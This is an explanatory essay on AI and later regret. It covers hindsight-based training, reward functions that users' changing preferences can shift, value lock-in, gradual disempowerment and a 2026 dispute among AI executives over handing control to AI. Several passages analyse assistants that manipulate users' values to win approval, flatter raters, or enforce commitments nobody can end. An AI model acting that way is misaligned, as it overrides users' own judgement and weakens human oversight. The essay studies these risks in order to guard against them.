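| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
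|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Asking whether they would return the product is also a good test of regret, if regret means a preference.

The welfare agency could apply the same idea cheaply by having its contractor ask claimants to rate the AI system after they learn whether they will be paid. If the contractor asks them straight after a conversation, the system may learn to tell everyone that their claim looks strong.

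Hindsight training corrects mistaken predictions but assumes that preferences stay the same. Both formulas use the same U, and in the human study the researchers told participants what to look for, so the preference for 8K resolution could not change. The method can therefore prevent regret like that of Sam, who ordered an exotic dish and got sick, but it does not address regret like that of Kim, the banker whose values changed. Liang and colleagues also prove that simulating further into the future brings the rater's judgement closer to the full value of the outcome, but looking further ahead also makes it less safe to assume that the user will still want the same things.

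The method also needs an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Sharma and colleagues found that the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people think and feel, and a user may never find out whether a former partner secretly misses them. If the simulated user kept believing that the partner did, they would rate the assistant highly in hindsight too.

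### When the assistant can change the judge

If a developer also lets the simulated user's preferences change, the assistant can earn a better verdict by influencing those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Researchers usually model an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. The system takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, an action can also change the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things. Each θ has its own reward function, so the user's current and future reward functions can score the same step differently. The developer has to choose which scores to add up.

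In the simplest example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 by his present standard, but it turns him into someone who enjoys them, and each one after that scores 100. If a system adds up Bob's approval at each moment, three conspiracy theories come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing a user if the changed user would approve more on average in the long run than an unchanged one could.

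Training on a final verdict strengthens the incentive because the user's early objections no longer count. Suppose an assistant works with the trainee for three months and can follow any of the plans below, whose scores are invented. By her present standard, she wants to become a good writer, but the assistant could persuade her to adopt a standard by which writing is a waste of time.

| Plan | By her present standard | By the persuaded standard | By the standard she ends up with |
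|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Coach her | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Write her reports | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Write her reports and persuade her that writing isn't worth learning | 2 | 9 | 9 |

An assistant that maximised her final approval would coach her, as she wants, if it couldn't persuade her. If it could, it would write the reports and persuade her, because that plan scores 9 and coaching scores 7. Writing the reports without persuading her would score only 3, so persuasion accounts for 6 of the 9 points. As with the agency's later public, the choice produces the approval that seems to justify it.

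Giving her present standard some of the weight helps, but less than it first appears, because the assistant can look for better ways to persuade her. With a future weight of w, the last plan is worth 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w, which is more than 7 only if w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the assistant found a way to raise her final approval from 9 to 12, the last plan would win whenever w was above 0.5. Unlike an official who predicts the public's values and has a fixed number to weigh, the assistant can keep raising her final approval.

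Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective in some ways, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The assistant can win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

### Why no simple objective works

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. There is a plausible reason to choose each one, but each can either reward the assistant for unwanted influence on users or prevent it from being useful.

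| What the assistant aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the standard the user then has | It pays to change the user early and collect approval later |
| Approval by the user's final standard | Any change that ends in approval looks good |
| Approval by the user's initial standard | The assistant can lock in old values, and may still change the user |
| Approval by the standards the user would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help the user do better than that, and may still change them |
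| Approval at each moment, but without altering how the user's standards would have developed | Almost any useful action may break the rule |
| Approval of the next step only | Clickbait scores well, and the assistant can't plan |
| Approval by one standard that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose the standard, and pursuing it can lead the user away from it |
| Results at least as good as having no assistant, by every standard the user could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies |

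The initial standard seems safest because it gives the assistant no credit for winning the user over. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing him such theories and will try to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every year may not help, because he may give the same answer. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial standard may encourage those patterns.

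An assistant can change someone even by serving the standard they started with. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. The assistant motivates him to become a poet, and he then finds that he dislikes it. By his initial standard, he should remain a poet, so the assistant keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

Shortening the assistant's planning horizon rules out plans that take many steps, such as three months of persuasion. But clickbait works in a single step, and its harm appears only later, when users lose trust in the system's recommendations. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, so a change that prevents one kind of influence can encourage another.

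The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits an assistant to influence people only if the result scores at least as high as having no assistant under every standard they could come to have. In the trainee's case, this rules out coaching. Under her present standard, coaching scores 7 and having no assistant scores 5, but under the persuaded standard they score 2 and 3. That second standard is enough to rule out the help she asked for, even though she would hold it only if the assistant had talked her into it.

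Dismissing the persuaded standard as illegitimate seems right for the trainee, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't show when to do so. The same numbers can fit a change that most people would welcome. Suppose Bob hates the idea of long novels, finds the first one a chore, and then loves them for the rest of his life. A developer who bans the influence in the trainee's case must also ban it in Bob's, unless they use information that isn't in the scores, such as how the change happened and whether Bob would have agreed to it.

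Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is some comfort, but unlike most friends who give advice, an AI assistant can be the product of trial and error over thousands of ways to win approval.

### Asking users which changes they want

The user can supply some of the missing information. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't tell a welcome change from an unwelcome one by its cause alone. It also needs to know people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, like Giang's wish to care more about frivolous things. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed his taste would be doing him a favour.

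People also care how their preferences change. The trainee may be happy to lose interest in writing if she tries other work and likes it better, but not if her assistant wears her down. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for their consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content beforehand. A system could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who has watched several 1970s musicals can say whether this reflects a real taste.

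This handles the trainee's case better than most of the eight objectives do. If the assistant asked her on the first day, she would presumably refuse to let it talk her out of caring about writing, but she might be glad for it to make her enjoy writing more. A rule against altering how her standards develop would forbid both.

But consent requires the system to predict the change, which is harder than describing what is in a film. Paul would add that if the change is transformative, the user can't fully understand what they are agreeing to. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could manipulate people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, which would make this harder, but they leave open by how much.

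A user may also refuse a change that would be good for them. Charlie might not consent to a chatbot that questioned his unhealthy thoughts, and a strict consent rule would then leave those thoughts unchallenged, much as the initial-standard objective does. This seems acceptable when the user is a competent adult, because he can change his answer later. It is less acceptable if he talks mainly to the assistant, since it may have shaped the thoughts that lead him to refuse.

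### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think some influence is unavoidable, because even how a system asks people what they want can affect their answers. They would let an assistant try to improve a user's well-being, but only within five limits on how it changes the user. It should keep conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, identity and values within bounds, and the user should be able to endorse the whole process afterwards. It should also limit how much it changes the user's preferences, and it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open.

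The trainee's case shows why Kanwal and Tran need more than one limit. They judge endorsement by the preferences someone has at the end, so the plan to persuade her would easily pass that test. It might also reduce inner conflict, since she would no longer be torn between saving effort and learning to write. Falsely telling her that employers no longer care about writing would break the rule about beliefs. But the assistant could persuade her without false claims, by reminding her every Tuesday how pleasant a free evening is.

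The limit on influence could still stop it. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with what those preferences would have been under some baseline, add up the gaps over time, and require the total to stay within a budget. Suppose the trainee rates the importance of writing at 8 out of 10 and would keep doing so without the assistant. If persuasion lowers her rating by one point a week for six weeks, the gaps add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so a budget of 10 would rule this out.

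This kind of budget measures how far preferences move, not whether the change is good. If coaching raised her rating from 8 to 10 in the first week and it stayed there, the gaps would add up to 12 and the coaching would fail. If persuasion instead lowered her rating by 1.5 points in the first week and it stayed there, the total would be 9 and the persuasion would pass. Kanwal and Tran also cap the change at each step to limit its speed, but their formula caps the size of the gap at any one time rather than how quickly it opens. With a cap of 2, the sudden fall would pass that test as well.

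The baseline matters too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might have to be compared with a human tutor, who would also change a student's preferences. They accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose present path involves addiction, because it counts recovery as influence to be limited. They also leave open how large the budget should be and how to measure a preference.

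Their proposal is therefore closer to a list of what a developer should monitor than to a rule an assistant could follow today. The list is useful because a developer who tracked only endorsement would miss the persuaded trainee, whereas also checking whether she could still write a report would reveal the problem. Kanwal and Tran add that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems sensible, since an assistant that someone consults every day for years needs more scrutiny than one that converts currencies.

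### What developers tell their models

Companies have to decide how their assistants should behave before there is a complete theory of preference change. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should act. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

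Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. Both are relevant to users' reliance on AI. If the trainee told the assistant on Monday that she wants to learn to write, it has evidence on Tuesday that her request for a finished report may not reflect everything she wants.

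These values don't determine what the assistant should do next. Faithfulness to the trainee's intent could mean following Tuesday's request or remembering Monday's aim, and respect for her agency could mean helping her practise or letting her decide that she is too busy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The trainee's request is difficult because the considerations support different answers.

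Anthropic takes a broadly similar approach. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The current text dates from January 2026, a month after the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so their results can't show how well it works. Anthropic could test this by repeating the study and comparing the results, though a change in who uses Claude could also affect the rates.

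Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers prepared 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model's scores to select among them. Selecting higher-scoring answers made little difference to the share that were disempowering. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that a developer who cares about users' later judgement has to train for it specifically, rather than rely on general aims.

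Written guidance has an advantage over an objective hidden in training data because users can read it and object. An assistant can also ask each user which of their wishes should count. On Tuesday, it could remind the trainee of what she said on Monday, offer to help with an outline, and write the report if she still wants it to.

The same approach works when a user asks an assistant to sell the family house and the assistant predicts that they will want it back within five years. If the prediction rests on a fact the user has overlooked, such as how much rents nearby are rising, the assistant should tell them, because they would want to know that now. If it rests on an expected change in the user's values, the assistant can mention this and then carry out the sale, since the user is entitled to decide how much weight to give their later values. The developer shouldn't score the assistant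 simply by how content the user is in five years, because the assistant could earn a high score by finding them a better home or by spending those years telling them that the old house was never worth missing.

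## Could AI deployment stop people acting on later regret?

If the public later wants its caseworkers back, this will help claimants only if people can act on it. Replacing caseworkers with AI could prevent that in three ways. People might regret the deployment but be unable to reverse it. They might lose the skills and institutions they would need to judge the AI system or run an alternative. Or the AI they use every day might keep their values from changing, so that they never come to care about a human hearing or regret losing it.

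A satisfaction survey would detect regret among people who feel trapped. It would be less useful if people could no longer tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. It also could not show whether people were content because the service was good or because AI had kept their values from changing.

### Commitments that nobody can end

A determined government could rebuild a staff of caseworkers, even if it took years, but AI could create obstacles that are harder to overcome. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine two countries that agree to limit their automated armies. The countries could build the limits into the armies themselves or have a separate AI system enforce the treaty. They could set up either arrangement to last indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

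The parties to an ordinary agreement can cancel it at any time if they all regret it, as the agency and its contractor could with a thirty-year contract. Even the document that Parfit's young nobleman signed could be cancelled by his wife. But if an AI system enforces a commitment against everyone who made it, nobody can release them from it.

People might still want such a commitment, because some threats and promises work only if nobody can withdraw them. Suppose a country threatens to retaliate if someone attacks it with weapons of mass destruction. After an attack, retaliating may only hurt the country further, and an enemy who foresees this may not believe the threat. Giving the decision to a system that nobody can switch off makes the threat believable. An off switch would let the country act on its regret, but it would also remove the reason for building the system.

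Institutions also change because the people who work in them change their minds. Dictators, for example, need soldiers and officials, who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The agency would face a much milder version of this problem. Caseworkers who come to think a rule is cruel can complain to a newspaper, resign, or quietly interpret it generously, whereas a fixed AI system will apply the rule in the tenth year much as it did in the first.

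In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Past regimes' goals changed when founders died and successors reinterpreted what they had written. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally in many places, correct copying errors, and check later systems against the originals. The argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and defend it, because outsiders could otherwise overthrow it.

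A welfare agency would not meet that demanding condition, because parliament could pass a law to end the contract. The argument is also about what will become technically possible. The fact that computers already copy files almost perfectly doesn't show that an AI system would apply "treat claimants fairly" in the same way for a century, as new kinds of work and family appeared.

Fast technological progress could cause trouble much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They illustrate the effect on decisions by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Regret also takes time to form. If claimants need ten years to find out what they have lost, and a century of technology arrives in that time, officials will have made many further choices that depend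 on Replace before most people object to it.

Making regret hard to act on can be useful. A treaty limiting automated armies may be worth having because a later government can't leave it on a whim, and many countries deliberately make basic rights difficult to repeal. But those protections can usually still be amended, for example by a large majority or after a long delay.

### Losing the means to judge

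A public can keep the legal power to reverse a decision and still lose the ability to use it well. Suppose parliament can bring back the caseworkers whom an AI system replaced at any time. Someone would still first have to notice that the system was wrongly refusing people, which requires checking its decisions against judgements reached some other way.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) explains how this checking could disappear even if everyone would prefer it to continue. Hila models the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates than if they all do.

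Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency keeps 100 auditors, who can either check the AI system's decisions by hand or approve them unread. Checking takes 3 points of effort from an auditor. Each auditor who checks also gives all 100 auditors, including herself, 0.1 points each by helping to maintain their shared understanding of what a correct decision looks like. If they all check, each gets 100 × 0.1 − 3 = 7. An auditor who stops while the others continue saves 3 points and loses only 0.1, so she gets 9.9. The others have the same reason to stop, and once they all have, each gets 0.

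According to Hila, people keep delegating as long as enough of the answers satisfy them, and change their approach when they see too many errors. This safeguard works only while they can recognise an error. Hila thinks communication and institutional rules can prevent the worst outcome. For instance, the agency could require every auditor to decide fifty claims a month before seeing the AI system's answer. Hila also thinks these patterns of behaviour are stable but not permanent, because a change in conditions can shift people from one to another.

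This theoretical argument shows how people who each act sensibly could lose a skill together, but not how often they do. The agency could test for this loss by having its auditors review a sample of old claims without AI every year and recording whether their accuracy falls.

Even that test would miss a change in the rules themselves. Hila borrows the term *reverse adaptation* from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who used it for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose parliament abolishes an allowance for "exceptional hardship" because nobody can define it precisely enough for the AI system. Claimants who would have received it now have no grounds for appeal, and the auditors find no mistake because the decisions follow the rules.

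*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. States and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička summarises the expected results: people lose their part in economic decisions, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and government becomes an efficient bureaucracy without working democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

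The agency's caseworkers show how this might work on a small scale. If two thousand of them think a new rule is unjust, they can strike and stop payments. A minister can more easily ignore two thousand claimants who think the same.

But governments also listen to people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that votes are less useful to people who can't tell which policy is hurting them, or who depend on the government's own systems to find out. It is therefore important to have an independent source of information about the agency, such as a claimants' charity that collects its own records of refusals.

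### When chatbots and users confirm each other's views

People might keep the power to reverse Replace and the skill to judge it, but never develop the values that would make them regret it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose one way AI could cause this. Developers train chatbots on what people write and prefer. People consult the chatbots, take the answers as independent support for what they already thought, and become more confident in it. Developers then train the next version on what these people write and prefer.

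The researchers' mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. For the agency, this could be the percentage of claims the AI system wrongly refuses. Each person regularly gets a little evidence of their own. The adviser combines everyone's estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and tells everyone the result. Each person then gives that result a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's estimate at its stated confidence, and a weight of 0.1 means dividing that confidence by ten. The people don't talk to one another.

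They go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. What you tell the adviser comes back to you as part of its answer, and you treat it as news. Each trip around this loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is 0.9, a piece of evidence has 35 per cent of its original weight after ten trips. New observations gradually outweigh old ones, and everyone's estimate approaches the true figure. If the result is 1.1, the same evidence has about 2.6 times its original weight after ten trips and 117 times after fifty. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it can't outweigh the old, and early errors persist. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will not settle on the truth if the result is above 1. In all 15 of their simulations at 1.1, the group became confident of a false value.

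With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold. Whether the threshold is easy to reach depends on how the adviser combines people's estimates. If it averaged them, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the quantity compared with the threshold would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than an equally confident estimate of their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million may sway someone less than a conversation with five friends.

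The model also assumes that there is a true answer. An audit can establish how many claims the AI system wrongly refused, but there may be no fact about how much a human hearing matters. The researchers therefore also simulated disagreements about politics and values. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of GPT-4.1 Nano played an expert whose opinions in fact came from the group. After many rounds of consultation, the simulated people had moved close to one end of the range of opinion on every topic.

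The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the set-up made agreement likely. The simulated people were told to consult the expert and trust it to a set degree, and they received no new evidence about the world. Human claimants, by contrast, would keep hearing from neighbours the agency had refused.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real users' conversations from WildChat, a public dataset in which 167,062 people used versions of ChatGPT through another website. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could study three dates when the site switched to a newer version, and the trend turned downward at each. In an analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users that allowed for differences between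 individuals, all six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

A narrower range of messages is weak evidence of fixed values. People may ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions because they have learned what it does well, and still argue about the rest with their friends. The researchers say they don't yet know why the declines followed the updates, and they call for randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users and not others. To test whether chatbots make values more fixed, researchers would also need to ask both groups about their values before and after the experiment.

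### How far behind could people's values fall?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a slower process. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, consider personal assistants that learn what their users value and then reinforce it. When circumstances change, the assistant keeps pulling its user back towards the values it learned earlier. (An assistant that talks someone into new values is a different problem.)

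Their model gives each person a set of values, V, and each assistant a picture of those values, M. A third quantity, E, stands for the values that would serve the person best in present circumstances. Without influence from other people, and leaving out small random changes, V and M change at these rates:

change in V = α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user, w_learn is how quickly the user adapts through their own experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. (This w_learn has nothing to do with the future weight, w.)

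Suppose circumstances change steadily, so that E moves at a constant speed v. After a while, V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind. We can find those distances by setting both rates of change equal to v. The second equation becomes v = λ(V − M), so the assistant's picture is v/λ behind the user's values. Substituting this into the first equation gives

v = −α(v/λ) + w_learn(E − V)

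and therefore

E − V = (v/w_learn)(1 + α/λ)

Tomašev and colleagues write the same result as (α + λ)v / (λ × w_learn). Without an assistant's influence, α is 0 and the lag is v/w_learn. If α is 0.5 and λ is 0.05, the lag is 1 + 0.5/0.05 = 11 times as long. The table uses the paper's defaults for the speed of change (v = 0.002 per step) and for people's own learning (w_learn = 0.05).

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | Distance behind | Steps behind |
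|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 220 |

The paper doesn't give the length of a step. If a step were a month, people without assistants would be less than two years behind, and those in the last row would be more than eighteen years behind. If changing circumstances gave the public good reason to care about a human hearing, people with strong, slowly updating assistants would still come to regret Replace, but more than sixteen years later than they would without assistants. By then, there might be no experienced caseworkers left to train new ones.

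Values in this version of the model never stop changing. The last row describes a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, because the public eventually moves at the same speed as its circumstances. This is no longer true if institutions follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add a term, κ, for how strongly the public's values pull the environment towards them. The environment's steady speed then becomes

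v / (1 + (κ/w_learn)(1 + α/λ))

where v is now the speed at which outside forces alone would move it. If κ equals w_learn, society moves at half that speed without AI influence and at one twelfth of it with the figures in the last row. The researchers call this *double stagnation*, because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

Users may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, people rely less on an assistant when its picture of them is out of date, but not when they and the assistant are out of date together. In one simulation, strongly influenced users stayed far behind after a sudden shift in circumstances, yet kept using their assistants heavily for the rest of the run. The researchers call this a *trust trap*.

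How much of this will happen depends on α, and there is little evidence about its size. Tomašev and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue, and another in which short conversations with AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. These experiments show that AI can influence people, but it moved them away from their earlier views, whereas α in the model measures a pull back towards views the user already held.

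The model also leaves out ways an assistant could help someone adapt. An assistant that told a taxpayer how the agency treats claimants in another town might increase w_learn. Under the formula, with the default figures, an assistant would cancel out its own drag if it doubled the speed at which its user learned from the world. With the figures in the last row, it would have to make learning eleven times as fast.

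### Does a changing world decide which values are best?

In the model, people do better the closer their values are to E, so any lag makes them worse off. This assumption is reasonable for some habits. For example, someone who moves from a village to a city may do better by becoming less trusting of strangers. The assumption is much less reasonable for values in general, because circumstances can reward bad values.

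Suppose ten years after Replace, claimants who accept the AI system's first answer get their money sooner, while those who insist on explaining themselves wait for months. The environment now favours people who don't mind going unheard. By the model's measure, a claimant who still thinks she is owed a hearing has fallen behind, and an assistant that encourages her is holding her back. But she may be right, and the agency created the conditions in which her view puts her at a disadvantage.

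Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong attachment to older values might protect people when a change is harmful. The elevenfold lag could therefore delay regret that people ought to feel, or it could preserve a standard by which they can still see that something has gone wrong, and the formula gives the same number in both cases.

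Their proposed solution, *adaptive alignment*, has the same problem. The assistant would weaken its pull and update its picture of the user more quickly whenever the user's values fell too far behind E. To do this, it would need to know what E is. The researchers say a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. If a developer chose income or social acceptance as the signal, the assistant would abandon a user's values whenever they reduced the user's income or social acceptance.

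### Reasons to doubt that lock-in will last

Both models leave out competition. Qiu and colleagues model a single central adviser, and Tomašev and colleagues model a population whose assistants all have the same settings. Real users can ask two chatbots the same question and compare the answers, and a company could attract people who want an assistant that challenges them. But competition may also favour assistants that agree with their users, since users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values.

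Frequent updates could help too, but how an AI system learns from its users matters. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns more quickly from its user causes less delay. In the other model, an adviser that gives more weight to what its users say is more likely to lock in their errors. Developers can take both results into account if they separate learning what a user cares about from learning what is true. For example, an assistant can quickly learn that its user has started to care about human hearings without presenting that user's opinion to everyone else as independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues mention other forces against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people. They also point out that, after years of research on whether recommendation systems create echo chambers, reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion.

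Jedlička objects more generally that accounts of gradual decline describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next, but leave out how people notice, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People may even react to what they expect AI to do before it does it, and some already have. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

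This objection is strongest while people still have ways to resist. Opponents of Replace can strike, sue or vote out the government before the last caseworker leaves, but they have fewer options afterwards. Conflict can also entrench a system if the winners then protect it. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social processes that forecasts should consider, so the objection is mainly to treating decline as smooth and unopposed.

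History gives the sceptics some support. Empires and established churches have lost power that once looked permanent. Simulated populations contain no reformers, scandals or lost wars, and the DeepMind model doesn't even include births and deaths, though the arrival of young people who never held the old values is one of the main ways a society's values change. But every past institution depended on human staff, whom its opponents could sometimes win over. Finnveden and colleagues' argument concerns institutions without this weakness, so past collapses are weaker evidence about them than about an agency whose AI system still answers to an elected parliament.

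### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, after an Axios report on the 25th, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to *superintelligent* AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems.

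Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." According to Mills, Amodei also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

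Supporters of handing some decisions over to AI compare them to driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The comparison works best where people will keep agreeing about what counts as a good result. The public will almost certainly still want to avoid car crashes, but it may well change its mind about what a claimant is owed.

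Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said earlier that month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and, as Castro reports, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic in the remarks Axios quoted.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out particular tasks. He thought greater autonomy was clearly desirable for many of these tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to slow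 or stop some deployments to limit job losses or keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own.

Amodei accused rival executives of using slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

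All these companies sell AI that takes over work from people and have a commercial interest in seeming responsible, so their statements are limited evidence of what they will do. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, so their stated positions are also closer than they appear in the argument. Some Anthropic employees may disagree with their chief executive, but the only public evidence of this is anonymous accounts.

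People could also lose control without anyone recommending it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep all their current legal powers but not know when to use them.

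Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks doesn't settle what the welfare agency should do, though it is useful for cars and cancer drugs. Deciding a claim is both a task and a use of the state's power over someone who may be unable to pay the rent. An agency that drifts into Replace may treat each step as one more task. None of these steps will look like a handover of government at the time, so officials would need to decide in advance which ones require the public's consent.

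## Does possible regret justify delay or reversible deployment?

Officials who are unsure how a later public will judge Replace could wait until they know more before disbanding the caseworkers, or they could introduce the AI system in a way they can undo. Both options have drawbacks, so the officials need to know how much the flexibility is worth.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop unspoilt land when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its natural state. People who preserve the land now can still choose to develop it later. *Option value* is the worth of keeping such a choice open until people know more. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

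Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two calculations. In simplified form,

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E is the expected value. In the first term, the decider learns how much the land is worth and then picks the better option. In the second, the decider has to pick the option that is better on average. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway.

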